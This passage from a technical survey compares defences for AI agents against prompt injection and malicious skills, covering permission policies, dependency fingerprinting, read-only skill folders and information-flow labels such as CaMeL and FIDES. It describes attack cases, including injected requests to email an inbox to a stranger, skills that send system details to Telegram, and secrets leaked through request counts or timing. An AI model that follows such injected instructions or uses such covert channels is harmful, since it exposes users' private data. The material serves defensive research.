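*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) sets rules for the agent's tool calls instead. A rule can depend on a call's arguments, for example allowing a chat message only if the recipient is Alice. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the initial rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more.

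A separate program checks every proposed change. If A(P) is the set of all tool calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Progent can change a policy without approval only if the new policy allows nothing the old one didn't. Suppose a user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in an email, and the list includes posting a summary of recent messages to the user's chat account. Progent needs approval to add the tools for reading messages and posting to chat. Once the agent has looked up the user's chat name, Progent can restrict the posts to that name without approval. If one of the messages contains an injected request to email the inbox to a stranger, a manipulated model can propose adding permission to send email but can't grant it. The approver can be a person or a fixed setting, such as one that refuses all expansions.

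Progent reduced the success rate of prompt injection from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, travel and banking tasks, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on the ASB benchmark. The agent remained about as useful. The approver in these tests accepted every expansion of the agent's permissions, so the results mainly reflect how well the model wrote the rules. On AgentDojo, the initial rules alone reduced the success rate to 2.5%. Only 6% of the later changes required approval, which suggests that users would see few approval requests.

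These tests did not include malicious components. Shi and colleagues assume that an attacker controls outside data but not the agent's standing instructions, whereas an installed skill adds its name and description to those instructions. Progent's rules apply to the command that starts the PDF script but not to what the script does next. A user who installs strangers' code would therefore still need a sandbox.

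*SkillScope* goes further into the skill and judges each action against the user's current request. An action a is over-privileged for request p if

¬Auth(a, p) ∨ Unnec(a, p)

The system looks for actions that the user's request doesn't authorise or that the task doesn't need. To find unnecessary actions, it generates suitable requests and runs the skill twice on each, once normally and once with the action removed. A language model then judges whether the second run still did what the user wanted. One real skill tracks hours of concentrated work. To graph the past week for a user, it needs to read some local records, but its instructions also had the agent collect details about the computer and send the report to an outside Telegram account.

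The researchers confirmed over-privileged actions in 6,590 of 68,312 skills, or almost 10%. This figure includes non-malicious skills with careless instructions, so it isn't an estimate of malware.

When the unneeded actions were deleted outright, agents could complete only 144 of 249 legitimate tasks. SkillScope instead rewrites the skill so that the agent takes such an action only when the request calls for it. Agents could then complete all 249 tasks, and the number of over-privileged actions fell from 472 to 54. Analyzing and rewriting each skill used about 46,700 tokens, which a marketplace would have to pay for once per version.

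However, some of these conditions are sentences in the skill's instruction file, so they only work if the model follows them. In some of the 54 remaining cases, the agent missed the restriction among the surrounding text. SkillScope therefore seems best suited to non-malicious skills that do too much. *SkillScope* recommends sandboxes and similar controls for attacks that its analysis can't observe.

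| System | What holds the permissions | Measured protection | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillGuard | Each skill, through a list shared by the session | Successful attacks fell from 35.3% to 20.7% (blended) and from 36.7% to 18.0% (obvious) | 24.7% more tokens, and completed tasks fell from 87.1% to 80.6% |
| AgentBound | Each MCP server | Stopped attacks from 8 of 14 servers, and some from a ninth | Under 1 millisecond per operation, and up to about 0.4 seconds at startup |
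| Progent | The agent, for its current task | Successful prompt injections fell from 39.9% to 1.0% and from 70.3% to 3.9% | Approval for 6% of rule changes on AgentDojo |
| SkillScope | Each action, depending on the request | 88.56% fewer over-privileged actions | About 46,700 tokens per skill version |

The percentages aren't comparable across the four systems, because each team tested a different kind of attack. A company could use several of the systems together. For instance, AgentBound would confine the servers, and Progent would limit which of their tools the agent could call for a given task.

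### Who writes the manifest

Skill authors know their components best, but if frameworks began to enforce manifests, authors would probably request too many permissions, as phone app developers did. At present they more often declare too little, although Pandey and colleagues found that skill authors' tool lists tended to include file reading that the skill didn't need. Encouraging authors to declare more may not make their declarations accurate. Authors listed tools for 17.7% of skills on ClawHub and 9.9% on SkillsMP, but 88% of the ClawHub lists left something out, compared with 31% on SkillsMP.

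The skill format also lacks a checkable way to declare access to passwords or environment variables. According to Pandey and colleagues, the standard's public repository contains four proposals to add fields for such permissions.

Software can draft a server's permission manifest. Bühler and colleagues had language models read a server's code and documentation several times and combine the results into one manifest. They sent 96 of these manifests to the servers' developers and reported that 80.9% were correct. That figure is based on only 21 responses, of which 17 accepted the manifest and four rejected it. Another 71 developers never replied, and four were still discussing the matter. One developer pointed out that the server contacted online services and never read local files. Another wanted access to environment variables limited to the ones the server used.

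In a separate check, two of the researchers wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers, and the generated manifests were identical for 28 of them. Most of the differences were permissions missing from the generated manifests. This is the safer mistake, because a missing permission stops the server from working and somebody will notice.

An accurate generated manifest can still list dangerous permissions. If a weather server contains code that reads saved passwords, a good generator will list permission to read them, and someone then has to check whether the server needs it. Pandey and colleagues suggest that a marketplace or an independent assessor could prepare and sign a profile of each skill's abilities, with supporting evidence. They haven't built or tested this.

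The party granting permissions can also limit what a component gets, however much its author requests. Progent supports fixed rules that apply to every task, and a company's rule can take priority over those of developers and users. If the company forbids sending customer records outside the company, a task-specific rule can't allow it. An individual user has no such policy and is likely to accept a long list of requested permissions, for the same reasons that people approve repeated prompts.

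### Tying a grant to a version

A framework could tie a grant to a fingerprint of the skill's files, as version pinning does, and ask the user for approval again when the fingerprint changes.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Versioned Transitive Dependency-Closure Binding and Operation-Time Effect Governance for Agent Skills*, explain why checking a skill's own files isn't enough, using the example of a skill that pays invoices with the help of a second skill for bank transfers. The user authorises one payment to one supplier, but the helper updates itself and the new version changes the recipient. The main skill's files and signature stay the same, so a fingerprint of its folder would still match.

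Adding the helper to a list of fingerprints solves only part of the problem. The list may omit parts, such as a program that the skill downloads on first use. It also doesn't record how the parts connect, so a program that ran only inside a sandboxed helper could later run directly without any change to the list. And if the framework checks the list when it loads the skill, a part can change between that check and the payment.

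Zhu and Wang propose a system called ClosureBound, which represents everything a skill relies on as a graph. The nodes include its instructions, files, helper skills, software packages, models and online services, and the links record which of them calls or loads which. The system computes a fingerprint for every node and link and combines them into a single value, ρ. The grant stores this value together with the purpose, the permitted recipients, a limit on the effects and an expiry date. Immediately before the payment, the system rebuilds the graph and computes ρ again. It refuses the payment or asks for a new grant unless

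ρ(now) = ρ(granted)

The grant also applies the same limit to a payment whether the agent makes it through a payment tool, a shell command or a web browser, provided the system recognises the action as a payment. The system blocks kinds of action it can't interpret, or holds them to a cautious limit.

For the PDF skill, a new release of the library used by the extraction script would cancel the grant, even if nothing in the skill's folder had changed. Repairs would cancel it too. Almost all skills that depend on outside software leave some of it unpinned, so users could have to reapprove the same skill often. Skill authors could prevent most of these requests by pinning the versions they use.

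ClosureBound is a formal design that nobody has yet tested with working agents. Zhu and Wang proved its properties under stated assumptions, and a program that explored 84,608 possible states of the model found no violation. One assumption is that the system can find everything a skill depends on, which is difficult with real skills. The researchers examined 549 public skills, of which 526 came with extra files. Only 21 of those named every extra file in full, 67 contained links that led outside the skill's folder, and none listed its dependencies in a header field. An online service can also change its software while keeping the same address, so ClosureBound can be no more reliable than the evidence the service provides about its version.

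### Preventing changes to a skill's code

Skills so rarely need their code altered during use that a framework could deny this permission to every skill without consulting a manifest. *Dynamic Malicious Skills in Agentic AI* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies skills whose code is harmless when published but whose instructions lead the agent to alter that code during use. A scanner that checks only code finds nothing wrong with such a skill.

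The researchers found that benign skills almost never need to change their own code. Of the 300 they ran, only one did, to work around a mistake in a file path, and it also completed its task without the change. They also searched the instructions of 15,067 skills that contain scripts. Only 11 required a change to the skill's scripts folder, and eight of those needed it only to fill in the user's settings, which the user could supply in other ways.

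The defence makes the skill's folder read-only at the operating-system level and blocks attempts to copy the code elsewhere and alter the copy. The researchers tested it with OpenHands, an open-source programming agent, using the model Qwen3.6-35B, 300 skills and 12 kinds of malicious behaviour. Without a defence, 41.6% of the attacks succeeded. A written rule telling the agent not to modify skills reduced this to 21.4%. With the read-only folder and the block on copying, no attack succeeded, and all 300 honest skills still completed their tasks.

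A read-only folder is unusually good protection for so little effort, but it only stops attackers from changing the PDF skill's script after installation. It doesn't help if the script was already malicious when the user installed it, so the framework still has to limit which files the script can read and where it can send them.

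## Rules on where data may flow

SkillGuard let an email skill forward a whole inbox because it checked the action but not the message's contents. Information-flow control makes a permission depend on the data as well as the action. An agent could then be allowed to send email, but not email containing text from a private file.

### Labels and how results inherit them

Software that controls information flow attaches labels to the data an agent handles. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses two kinds. An integrity label records whether data came from a trusted source, such as the user's request, or an untrusted one, such as a web page. A confidentiality label records how secret the data is, either by marking it "public" or "secret" or by listing the people who may read it.

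If the agent makes something new, z, from inputs x and y, the result inherits the stricter label of each kind:

ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y)

The symbol ⊔, called a join, stands for the mildest label that is at least as strict as both. One untrusted input therefore makes the result untrusted. With lists of readers, only people who may read both inputs may read the result:

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

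Before each tool call, the framework checks the labels against a policy. One common rule allows an important action, such as a payment, only if everything that led to it is trusted. Another allows data to leave only if every recipient is allowed to read it. Ordinary code makes the check, so it works even when the model follows injected instructions.

Suppose the PDF skill extracts the text of a contract that only the user and the user's lawyer may read. The agent also fetches a public web page about standard payment terms. The secrecy rule then gives these results for outgoing requests:

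| Text in the request | Origin | Who may read it | Sent to the lawyer | Sent to a translation website |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the contract | Trusted | The user and the lawyer | Allowed | Blocked |
| From the web page | Untrusted | Anyone | Allowed | Allowed |
| From both | Untrusted | The user and the lawyer | Allowed | Blocked |

The rule also catches accidental leaks. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex asks an agent to answer some emails. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see the figures yet, has asked about them. Once the agent has read both emails, only people allowed to read both may read its reply. That leaves {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the agent can't send the reply to Marco without asking.

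Because a model mixes everything in its context, the framework can't tell which inputs shaped a particular sentence, so it normally gives the output the combined label of the whole context. This caution means that a reply to Marco about lunch would be blocked too. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes the extreme case as "label explosion", in which every piece of data ends up with every label and the labels become useless.

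Integrity labels cause a similar problem. If the model reads the web page before it decides to email the lawyer, the page may have influenced that decision. A strict rule would then block the email even though the lawyer is allowed to read the contract. An agent that regularly reads web pages and email would soon be unable to do anything important.

### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, avoids this by making the plan before the agent reads anything untrusted. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to use two models, one that can act and one that reads untrusted text. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain the design with a plan for an agent that has to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and tell Bob that a meeting is at 3pm:

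1. A privileged model receives the user's request but none of the chat messages. It writes the plan as a short program, which reads the channel, extracts Bob's address and sends the message.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes all the tool calls. It reads the channel and stores the messages with labels that record their source and permitted readers.
3. A quarantined model reads the messages and returns an email address. This model has no tools, so it can't carry out any instruction hidden in the messages.
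4. The interpreter stores the address in a variable, with a label showing that it came from the quarantined model and the chat.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter runs a policy written for the messaging tool. The policy examines the call and the labels of its arguments, then allows or blocks it.

Injected text can't add a step to this plan, because the plan exists before any model reads the messages. But the text could still make the quarantined model return an attacker's address instead of Bob's. To guard against this, a policy can use the labels to block sending private text to an address that came from an untrusted source.

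CaMeL calls its labels capabilities, although they are tags on data and not tickets that grant access, as in Saltzer and Schroeder's definition.

CaMeL checks each call only when the program reaches it, so an agent can do a lot of work before a policy stops it. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team whose agent must get approval before it disconnects a computer from the network. Their extension, CaMeLoT, examines the whole plan before it runs. If some path through the plan disconnects the computer without approval, CaMeLoT sends a description of that path back to the privileged model, which can then add the approval step.

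### Tasks lost under CaMeL

In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) compared CaMeL with their own system, ELBA. They ran CaMeL with recent models on the 21 Slack tasks in AgentDojo, the benchmark also used to test Progent. With the policies off, CaMeL still separates planning from reading but doesn't check where data goes.

| Model | CaMeL, policies off | CaMeL, policies on | ELBA, policies off | ELBA, policies on |
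|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 15 | 5 | 18 | 10 |
| Opus 4.8 | 16 | 6 | 16 | 9 |
| GPT 5.4 | 17 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| Sonnet 5 | 13 | 4 | 14 | 8 |

With its policies on, CaMeL completes nine to 12 fewer of the 21 tasks, depending on the model. Slack tasks are hard for CaMeL because many require the agent to read something before it can know what to do, and CaMeL's plan can't depend on what the tools return. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) quotes a completion rate of 67% for the whole benchmark with the policies on.

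ELBA loses fewer tasks because it lets the agent continue planning after reading untrusted data. The agent writes its actions as Haskell programs, and a type checker rejects any program that uses an operation outside the permitted set. When the agent reads data, it loses the right to take actions that the data's source shouldn't influence. ELBA takes about three times as long as CaMeL, mainly because it calls the model more often.

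Every model in Zhou and colleagues' comparison resisted all 105 of the benchmark's attacks, even with the policies off. The policies may still be needed, because the benchmark's attacks are old and a better one might succeed. To simulate such an attack, the researchers made the part of ELBA that reads data follow injected instructions. Up to 42% of the attacks then succeeded without policies, depending on the model, and none succeeded with them. However, the agents completed only 40% to 48% of their tasks with policies, compared with 67% to 76% without.

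### FIDES and the number of approvals

FIDES, a system built by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, also uses a quarantined model but hides less from the planning model. FIDES puts a tool's result in a variable only if reading the result would make the context's label stricter. The planning model can pass the variable to another tool unread or query the quarantined model about it. It can also open the variable, but FIDES then restricts what the agent may do.

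This helps with tasks in which the next step depends on the data. For example, a user might ask the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting it finds to the calendar. The quarantined model reads the emails and may answer only yes or no. A policy can let the planning model read this answer, because one word is very unlikely to carry an injected instruction. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date and participants into a variable, which the planning model passes to the calendar without reading it. A malicious email could still create a false meeting, but it couldn't make the agent start a bank transfer.

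Costa and colleagues tested FIDES without this yes-or-no feature on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o. They counted 152 successful attacks on an ordinary agent, 21 on FIDES with its checks off, and none on either agent with the checks on. The table gives the share of tasks completed without attacks. Its last column shows how many tasks depend on what the agent finds along the way.

| Type of task | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks | Tasks that depend on the data |
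|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 43.8% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 42.9% |

The policy is supposed to block many of the lost tasks. Several banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is also how a prompt injection works. Other tasks were lost because GPT-4o handled the variables badly, and a better model reduces these losses. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

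When a policy blocks an action, the framework can ask the user to approve it instead of ending the task. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures how often agents need a person. The baseline agent asks before every consequential action, as many products do. With the model o3-mini, it completed 24.3% of AgentDojo tasks without asking, compared with 50.1% for FIDES. On this measure, labeling data lets the agent do more without the user, who has to approve only the actions that the policy can't clear.

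Kolluri and colleagues' own system, Prudentia, raised the figure to 59.1%. It gives the planning model the policies, so the model can avoid steps that would break them. It can also prompt the user to vouch for a piece of data. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user can approve the email once instead of ten separate actions. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed about half as many approvals as FIDES (19.2 against 36.8) but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%).

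These tests assume that a person would notice and refuse any action that came from an injection. That is optimistic, since most testers in Anthropic's study approved a dangerous command. A careless answer is also more dangerous when the person is vouching for a whole email, because the agent will then trust everything in it.

### Six patterns for narrower agents

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that general-purpose agents can give reliable guarantees with current models. They recommend building agents for limited jobs and designing them so that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input cannot trigger any consequential action. They describe six ways to do this.

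| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker's text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through the results |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any outside data | Change what goes into a planned call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model examines each document and gives a restricted answer | Get its own document misclassified |
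| Dual LLM | One model plans and acts, and another reads untrusted text without tools | Falsify the values that the second model extracts |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program for the whole task, as in CaMeL | Change the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The framework removes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Influence the first step, such as a database query, but not the reply |

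The simpler patterns need no labels. A program that only extracts text from PDFs could follow a fixed plan: read the chosen file, run the extractor and save the result. Nothing written in the PDF could add another step. An assistant like OpenClaw can't work this way, because its users want it to handle requests that nobody planned for.

### Early use in products

Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework, a kit for building agents, as an experimental feature in May 2026. GitHub Copilot's command-line agent also supports it experimentally. GitHub's MCP server can label material from public repositories as public and untrusted, and material from private ones as private and trusted. An agent that has read both kinds then needs approval to post publicly. This restriction would have stopped the known attack on GitHub users, and it removes one part of the lethal trifecta. Copilot's version doesn't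 yet cover every tool or support other MCP servers.

Google has taken a looser approach in its Chrome browser. A separate model checks whether each action the browser's agent proposes fits the user's goal. According to Google, this model sees only a description of the action. Google says CaMeL partly inspired the design, but the check relies on the model's judgement rather than on labels.

Labels protect data only if developers apply them correctly. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) warns that the framework treats output from an unlabeled tool as trusted and public. Microsoft's documentation gives a safer default, untrusted and public. Under either default, if a developer forgets to label a tool that reads salary records, the framework will treat the salaries as public, and a secrecy rule won't stop them from leaving. Policies need the same care, because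 when each tool has its own policy, the guarantee depends on every one being correct and complete, as *SPA* (2026) points out.

Information can also travel in ways that are hard to label. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai and Wen, 2026) tracks it through paraphrases, decisions the data influenced and notes saved for later sessions. The paper's tool found more of these flows than a system modelled on FIDES, but it audits an agent's records afterwards and doesn't block anything. Tallam and Miller add that an agent can leak a secret through the number or timing of its actions. If the secret is a number, the agent can request a web page that many times, and whoever runs the website can learn the number by counting the requests. Lampson's program, which leaks data by varying the load on a machine, works in much the same way.

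### When the component's code bypasses the labels

CaMeL and FIDES protect an agent from malicious data, provided the agent and its tools are not themselves malicious. Kolluri and colleagues state that both systems trust the tools and that malicious instructions in tool descriptions are outside their scope. Someone who installs a stranger's skill can't assume that the agent or its tools are trustworthy.

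If the PDF skill's script is malicious and runs without a sandbox, it can send the user's tax return over its own network connection. The framework can't label or check this transfer because it doesn't go through a tool call.

The script can also make the labels wrong. According to Microsoft's documentation, a tool with no label of its own can pass on the combined label of its inputs, which makes sense for a tool that only transforms text. If the malicious script receives the contract but prints the tax return, the framework would give the tax return the contract's label. The agent could then email the tax return to the lawyer without breaking any rule.

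Costa and colleagues' formal model has a stricter rule, under which a result inherits the labels of everything the tool might have read. An unconfined script could have read every file in the user's account, so even the text of a public leaflet would be labelled as secret as the user's most private document. If a sandbox lets the script read only the contract, the output inherits only the contract's labels, which is correct. The sandbox therefore makes the labels on the script's output credible, as well as blocking the script's own connections.

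*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) describes a system that keeps private data out of the agent, apart from a short summary that the model receives with a reference number. To send an invoice, for example, the agent submits a request with the number. A policy engine approves that exact request, and a separate program checks the approval, fetches the invoice and sends it. Changing the recipient after approval makes the request invalid. With GPT-4o-mini, the system reduced the success rate of AgentDojo attacks from 31.5% to 0.6%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed also fell, from 70.1% to 60.8%. The system's security guarantee holds only if every outside action and every sensitive read goes through the trusted programs. A skill's script running with the user's full access would break that condition.

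### When the skill's instructions count as trusted

Confining a skill's script does not restrict the skill's written instructions, where Liu and colleagues found most of the malicious content. Labels handle a hostile web page well because the framework treats web pages as untrusted. But a skill's name and description enter the system prompt, which CaMeL and FIDES treat as trusted. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) describes this as an inverted trust assumption, since the attacker may be the skill's author, on whom the system expects to rely.

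If CaMeL's privileged model read a malicious skill before planning, the attacker's step could become part of the plan, and the separation of planning from reading would then protect a plan that already included that step.

A secrecy rule might still stop the contract from being sent to a stranger, depending on how the policy is written. The policy that Kolluri and colleagues use lets a message leave if either its recipients may read the data or the decision to send it came from a trusted context. The second condition lets users share private files on purpose. But if the framework trusts the skill's text, the policy treats an instruction in the skill to email the contract to a stranger as the user's own decision and allows the message. Requiring both conditions would block it, but the user would then need to give extra approval before sending the contract to, for example, a new accountant.

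If the framework instead labeled the skill's text as untrusted, the agent couldn't take any important action after reading it, even though people install skills so that agents will act on them. Asking the user to vouch for the text would let the agent act again, but it would also bring back the original problem, because users already vouch for a skill when they install it.

The framework could avoid this problem for the PDF skill by planning from the user's request alone, running the skill's script on the chosen file and never showing the planning model the skill's instructions. The skill would become a tool with one input and one output, rather like an old ChatGPT plugin. This works for extracting text, but it wouldn't work for a skill that explains how the accounts department files its invoices, because that skill is useful only if the planning model reads it.

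*RuntimeTickets* (2026) assumes that an attacker wrote every byte of the skill and can steer any model that reads it. The framework therefore fixes the important facts about a task before the skill runs. For a task that sends something, these are the recipient, a test that the item must pass and a limit on the total amount. Every outgoing connection then goes through a proxy, including those that a script opens itself. If the user asks the agent to send the contract to the lawyer, neither the skill's instructions nor its script can add another recipient.

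*RuntimeTickets* also sets a sensible standard for such defences: they must stop a malicious skill's harmful effect and still let a harmless version of the same skill finish its task. Without the second requirement, a system that blocked every skill would pass. Fixing the recipient in advance meets both requirements when the user has named the recipient. Meeting both is harder when the skill has to find the recipient, for example when the user asks it to choose a translator and send them the contract.
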